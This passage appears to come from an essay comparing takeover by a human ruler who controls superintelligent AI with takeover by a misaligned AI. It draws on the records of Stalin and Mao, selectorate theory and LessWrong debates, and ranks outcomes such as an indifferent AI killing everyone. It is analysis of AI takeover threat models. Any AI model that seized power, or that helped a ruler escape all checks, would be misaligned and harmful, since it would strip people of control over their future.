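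Growth is also an incomplete measure of how well someone rules. *Leader Value Added* lists Augusto Pinochet of Chile, along with Deng Xiaoping and Lee Kuan Yew, among the autocrats whose supporters point to fast growth, but Pinochet's government tortured and killed thousands of people. Still, the wide spread of outcomes means that Stalin and Mao can't be treated as typical autocrats. They show how bad the worst cases get, which matters a lot if a single ruler controls everything.

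### The personalities of strongmen

Many historians would agree that Stalin and Mao had dark triad traits. But it's circular to infer those traits from their atrocities and then use the traits to explain the atrocities. A better test would use the same method to measure the personalities of many leaders.

The nearest thing to this is by Nai and Toros, in *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020). They used experts' ratings of 157 candidates in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019, and compared 14 leaders with autocratic tendencies, including Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump and Viktor Orbán, with the rest. On a scale from 0 to 4, the averages were:

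| Trait | Autocrats (14) | All others (143) | Right-wing others (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

The gaps are large, but they shrink in comparisons with other right-wing politicians, where the gap in Machiavellianism is only marginally significant. Ordinary politicians can also score high, and Emmanuel Macron was among those above 3.5 for narcissism.

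For these scores, about six scholars rated each candidate from a distance, using only two statements per trait, such as whether the person "tends to be callous or insensitive". The experts leaned somewhat to the left, and all 14 autocrats were on the right. Nai and Toros chose the 14 because observers already described them as autocrats. The raters knew those reputations, and an expert who thinks a leader is dangerous may well rate that leader as callous.

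All 14 had also won power through elections, so they provide little evidence about people who would seize the whole world by force. The study gives Davidson's claim some support, but it can't show how strong the selection would be, and the selection arithmetic depends on that strength.

### Malevolence and fanaticism

Davidson's account of bad rulers is mostly about personality. David Althaus and his co-authors argue in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that beliefs can be just as dangerous. They define malevolence as high levels of the dark triad traits or sadism, and ideological fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good people and evil ones, and a willingness to use any means. Unlike malevolent people, who are usually selfish, fanatics may be ready to die for their cause.

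Althaus and his co-authors think that the leaders of fanatical movements, including Stalin and Mao, almost always have strong dark traits, and that people with these traits are drawn to beliefs that excuse cruelty. But many of their followers are ordinary people looking for meaning, which helps explain how cruel leaders find thousands of people to kill for them.

They judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and that fanatical actors were responsible for 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period. They say that they aren't historians and that many of the classifications are debatable. A reader commenting on the post objected that the killings of 1965–66, in which 500,000 to 1 million people died with Western encouragement, show how a worldview presented as free and rational can also lead to mass murder.

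The count excludes accidental famines because deliberate killing is better evidence of what people want for its own sake. Technology should make accidents like famine rarer, so what powerful people want will matter more. This gives the Great Terror more weight than its death toll alone would suggest. It also matters how accidental the famines were, since both rulers had heard about the starvation and carried on.

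Fanaticism strengthens Davidson's case in one way. A selfish ruler might lose interest in hurting people once there was nothing to gain from it, but someone who believes that the wicked deserve to suffer would not. Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 1,084 people and counted those who met three criteria: they would create hell if it didn't exist, thought evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and believed that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. The share was 11–14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Respondents didn't have to act on their answers, and few of these people would probably build a hell if they could. But the answers suggest that a wish for extreme cruelty doesn't require an unusual personality.

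It also means that screening leaders for dark traits would miss some dangerous people. A sincere believer with an ordinary personality could want to rule the world in order to save it. Screening an AI for dark traits could miss the same danger, since Althaus and his co-authors warn that a misaligned system could have fanatical values too.

### Would a ruler take good advice?

Davidson calls AI's greater competence "a very big deal". He worries about mistakes more exotic than famine, such as a human ruler mishandling threats, bargaining in which each side tries to commit itself first, or the possibility that our world is a simulation. He also mentions the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future invention could wreck civilisation unless someone takes extreme precautions.

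The Great Leap Forward supports the point that a ruler with immense power can make a catastrophic mistake. But Davidson concedes that a human ruler could take an AI's advice, so the risk of such mistakes is a reason to prefer AI takeover only if the ruler would ignore that advice.

Peng Dehuai told Mao what was wrong with the Great Leap Forward in time to save millions of people, and Mao treated the advice as an attack. Mao let his colleagues undo much of the Leap once the disaster was plain, but he later turned on some of them.

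An AI adviser might do better than Peng did. Peng was a famous general with a following in the army, and Mao suspected him of siding with the Soviet leaders, who disliked the communes. Advice from a system with no ambitions of its own would be less threatening. But a ruler who disliked an AI's advice could have the AI retrained to be more agreeable, and might then no longer hear the truth.

Whether a dictator wants honest advice may depend largely on the subject. Althaus and his co-authors point out that fanatical regimes often allow clear thinking in fields that bring them power, which is how the Soviet Union got nuclear weapons and Nazi Germany got the V-2 rocket. A fanatical ruler would probably want an AI's honest opinion about weapons and threats, though Stalin dismissed repeated warnings in 1941 that Germany was about to invade. Advice that contradicted the ruler's ideology, like Peng's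 criticism of the Leap, would be much less welcome.

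## Whether the record applies to a ruler who needs nobody

Every past dictator depended on soldiers, officials and workers, and eventually died. Obedient AI could free a ruler from needing other people, and perhaps from dying. If Stalin and Mao behaved as they did largely because of those limits, their records are a poor guide to how a ruler without those limits would behave.

### What rulers owe the people they need

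Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, quoted the cliché that "no person rules alone". Even Vladimir Putin can't collect Russia's taxes or hold the army's guns himself. He has to care what the people who do these things want, because they might remove him if they thought someone else would serve them better. Davidson agreed. He gave the example, in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, of a military coup in Ghana whose leaders became so unpopular across society that they eventually handed power back.

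Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), turns this idea into a general account of how rulers behave. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules, and the winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. According to the theory, how well a ruler treats the public depends largely on the size of that coalition.

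Imagine that clean water for a whole country costs $1 million, and that each person would be just as happy with $100 in cash. A ruler who needs 1,000 supporters can buy them all for $100,000 and won't build the waterworks. A ruler who needs 100,000 supporters would have to pay them $10 million, so it's cheaper to build the waterworks, and everyone gets clean water, including people whose support the ruler doesn't need.

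Bueno de Mesquita illustrates the theory with Leopold II. As king of Belgium, Leopold needed the support of parliament and, increasingly, of ordinary voters, and his governments passed laws to protect workers. In the Congo, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, he needed little more than a private army. His agents forced villagers to gather rubber, and millions of people probably died.

If AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and labourers, the winning coalition could shrink to nobody. Davidson and colleagues point out that a ruler could then replace even their closest allies. The ruler also wouldn't need an educated population or an ideology for supporters to rally behind. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy emerge because countries did better with educated, free citizens, and that AI could reverse this.

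Selectorate theory explains what rulers do to keep support. A ruler who needs nobody's support can spend everything on whatever they want, and the theory can't predict what that would be. Such a ruler wouldn't necessarily treat everyone as Leopold treated the Congolese.

Death might also stop being a limit on rulers. The philosopher William MacAskill, a colleague of Davidson's, calls death a "natural brake" on values and power structures in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks AI could lead to technology that stops ageing or copies minds into computers. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could have been a copy of him. This scenario is much more speculative than a robot army.

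### Would a secure ruler be kinder?

In the version of his essay that Forethought published, Davidson writes that people with dark triad traits often behave badly for instrumental reasons. Someone who already rules the world and has plenty of everything has less reason to mistreat others, so he thinks a human ruler might behave more morally once their power is secure.

The record gives this some support. In Gregory and colleagues' model of Stalin's terror, a dictator would have no reason to kill anyone if no revolt could succeed. Stalin also took the peasants' grain to feed cities and pay for factories, and a ruler with robots could do both without starving anyone.

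Insecurity may cause mistakes as well as cruelty. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a dictator whose repression makes losing power more dangerous for him, so he puts more weight on loyalty than on competence and makes worse decisions. A ruler with nothing to fear could avoid those mistakes.

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, takes the argument furthest in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence). He thinks that competing for power makes people worse, but that secure power "probably purifies". Most monarchs risked torture and death if they lost their thrones. He argues that nobles in imperial Russia rarely tormented their serfs for pleasure, that freeing the serfs would have impoverished the nobility, and that some of the worst abuses happened when a noble faced ruin. By contrast, a ruler with superintelligent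 AI could make everyone rich at almost no cost. Herd admits that all he knows about serfdom in this period came from asking AI models, so the example is weak evidence.

One reader objected that this was far too kind to the powerful. The reader argued that nearly everyone has chances to gain by hurting someone, and good people don't take them. If rulers torture people for a small profit, they hardly care about people, and they might do it for fun when there was no profit in it. Herd replied that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism, and that this is enough for a good future on average.

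But much of the decency in the record was instrumental too. When Stalin's government sent food to starving regions in the spring of 1933, it favoured farmers fit enough to sow the next crop. Nazi Germany let about 2 million Soviet prisoners of war die by early 1942, mostly of hunger, cold and disease. It fed the survivors a little better once it ran short of workers. A ruler with robots to do the work wouldn't have that reason to keep anyone alive.

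### Hitler without limits

In the LessWrong discussion of the essay that Forethought later published in revised form, one commenter said that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out. A critic replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler protected his inner circle while he pursued genocide, but he needed their cooperation. The critic argued that if Hitler could easily have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred, including an AI, he might well have killed more than 95% of humanity. He might have kept a large population of Germans he considered racially pure, but they would have been powerless compared with him. The critic thought this outcome would be ethically little better than extinction.

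The other commenter replied that once people have food and shelter, most of what they want involves other people. Some want love and others want everyone to cower before them. They can't have either if everyone is dead, and AI imitations probably wouldn't satisfy them.

The critic thought AIs might satisfy a ruler's need for company perfectly well, since developers could make them funnier, friendlier, braver and more attractive than any human. A ruler who didn't care about people might prefer the AIs. The other commenter conceded that this could be right, and saw a hint of it in people's attachment to chatbots, but guessed that the need for human company is too deep for AIs to satisfy.

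Even if a ruler who needs nobody still wants people around, that desire offers most people little protection. A ruler could satisfy a wish for company with a few thousand people, which wouldn't help the other eight billion. And a ruler who wants people to cower has a reason to keep them alive but afraid.

### How the ranking changes

Which takeover is worse depends partly on what one counts. It could be whether people survive, whether they could ever regain control, or what becomes of the rest of the universe. Here are four possible outcomes:

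| Outcome | Do people survive? | Could they regain control? | How good is the distant future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A selfish human gives away what is left over | Yes | Perhaps | Very good |
| A cruel human uses space to punish enemies | Many do | Perhaps | Worse than nothing |
| A partly kind AI wastes a lot | Yes | Probably not | Fairly good |
| An indifferent AI kills everyone | No | No | Worth little or nothing |

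The cruel human is better than the indifferent AI on survival and recovery, but much worse on the distant future. The partly kind AI is better than the cruel human on everything except recovery. So people who agree about what each ruler would do can still disagree about which takeover is worse.

### Survival

The commenter who doubted that humans would want extinction thought an AI takeover was much more likely to cause it, even if only as a side effect of the AI's goals. In the essay, Davidson says only that some humans may not care about extinction either, and cites the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who calls this position "successionism".

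The critics seem to be right on this measure. Feeding eight billion people would take a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources, so a ruler who controlled those resources would need only slight goodwill to save everyone. An AI might have that much goodwill, and Davidson expects it would, but we can be more confident that a human would, since most people do.

Extinction wouldn't necessarily leave the universe empty, though. MacAskill points out in the Forethought essay that an AI that killed humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so someone who cares mainly about the distant future has to ask how good that civilisation would be.

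### Recovery

The Soviet Union and China both changed course after their dictators died. Stalin died in March 1953, and within weeks his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. In February 1956 Nikita Khrushchev, the new party leader, told a closed session of a party congress that Stalin had built a cult around himself and had loyal communists tortured and shot. Khrushchev had helped carry out the Terror, and he didn't condemn Stalin's campaign against the peasants. That November he sent tanks to crush an uprising in Hungary. But terror on Stalin's scale never returned, and when Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in 1964, they let him retire.

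Mao died in September 1976. Within a month his successors had arrested his widow and three other radical leaders. Deng Xiaoping, who had twice lost his posts under Mao, returned the next year. In December 1978 a party meeting made economic growth the priority instead of class struggle. It also cleared the name of Peng Dehuai, who had tried to warn Mao about the Great Leap Forward. Over the next few years, peasants went back to farming as households and the communes disappeared.

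A dictator's death doesn't guarantee reform. One-party rule outlived both Stalin and Mao, and in North Korea the Kim family has handed power down twice with much less change. Reform came in Moscow and Beijing partly because the men who took over had opinions and interests of their own. If Stalin's officials had been AI systems loyal only to him, none of them would have wanted to give Khrushchev's speech denouncing him.

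In the LessWrong thread, one critic argued that people could recover from all but the very worst human takeovers more easily than from most AI takeovers. Davidson asked why, since a human who seized power would ask superintelligent AI how to keep it. The critic agreed, and said the AI might even offer the ruler immortality, but argued that a human would still be easier to kill or persuade than a superintelligence, and more likely to value the things other people care about.

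MacAskill describes how a ruler with such help could write a constitution, train an AI to enforce it, and store copies of that AI in several places. From time to time, someone could reload the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted from its goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means. The ruler could also choose the preferences of new AIs, and perhaps of new people, so that the population sincerely supported the regime and was certain never to rebel, which would make spying on them unnecessary.

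An AI that seized power could also do most of this, and it wouldn't have to solve ageing first. So human takeover is probably easier to undo, but perhaps only until the ruler has had time to follow advice from AI.

### Centuries to think it over

A ruler who never died might still have a change of heart. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd expects a ruler to spend decades or centuries reflecting, with an honest AI adviser and plenty of human critics, and doubts that many people could hold a grudge that long. He thinks most people would rather be a hero than a villain if both were equally easy. He gives a 90–99% chance of a good or very good outcome, and thinks most people would end up wanting others to be free and happy while keeping a lot of resources for their own projects.

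This depends on the ruler wanting to reflect. One of Herd's readers replied that comfort tends to make people complacent, and that moral progress often comes from hardship a ruler could avoid. MacAskill also mentions people who might alter their own minds to make their faith or politics unshakeable. Herd thinks someone with secure power is unlikely to give up the freedom to change their mind, but a fanatic might see doubt as a danger.

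In the discussion of *Alignment to Evil*, a LessWrong post about authoritarians who get control of superintelligence, one participant hoped that a permanent dictator would come to care about more and more people over the ages. Others replied that people can be very kind to those they care about and sadistic to everyone else, and that it's hard to persuade anyone to care about people who are hostile to them. A dictator would have many enemies. Treating people as toys for centuries might also make a ruler more callous.

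In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would converge on the best moral views, even with AI to help them think. They put more hope in trade, because people with different values who each control some resources can give up what matters less to them for what matters more. A sole ruler has nobody to trade with, so the outcome depends on one person's moral conclusions.

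### The distant future

The older view was hopeful about a selfish ruler because few selfish wishes concern distant galaxies, which other people could then use. A little algebra shows how strong this argument can be. One commenter in the LessWrong thread suggested that people value wealth roughly as its logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same. Suppose a ruler has R units of resources, keeps x of them, and puts a small value b on each unit that goes to other people. The ruler then maximises

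ln x + b(R − x),

which gives x = 1/b. If R is a trillion and b is one millionth, the ruler keeps a million units and gives away 99.9999% of the total.

The ruler gives away less if their goodwill also has diminishing returns. A ruler who maximises ln x + 0.01 ln(R − x) gives away only about 1%, though 1% of a trillion is still 10 billion. A ruler whose selfish wishes never run out, such as one who wants a statue on every planet, might give away nothing.

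The same algebra applies to cruelty. If b is the value the ruler puts on each unit spent on hurting enemies, nearly all the resources go to hurting them. In the discussion of *Alignment to Evil*, one person wrote that with superintelligent AI, even a tiny interest in other people's well-being could produce huge amounts of it. Another replied that this was equally true of a tiny interest in their suffering.

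Davidson lists s-risk, meaning suffering on an astronomical scale, next to sadism and revenge among the reasons to fear a human ruler. A survey by David Althaus and his co-authors, which asked about creating a hell, gives some evidence that people might want such suffering. The share who wanted a hell was about the same in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, which made one participant in the *Alignment to Evil* discussion suspect that they were joking. Joking doesn't explain as easily why the share was clearly higher in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. An AI could also cause terrible suffering, for example by carrying out a threat, but it would have less reason to want suffering for its own sake unless training had made it malicious.

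How much this risk counts against human takeover depends on how likely it is and how bad it would be. Herd puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10% for the people most likely to gain control. If a good future under a human ruler is worth 50 points, extinction 0 and a future full of deliberate torture −1,000, then human takeover is worth 39.5 points on average at a 1% chance of torture. At 10% it is worth −55, which is worse than extinction. A partly kind AI whose future was worth 30 points would be the better ruler once the chance of torture passed about 2%. But if the future full of torture is worth only −50 points, human takeover is still worth 40 points at a 10% chance, so the human is a better ruler than this AI across Herd's whole range.
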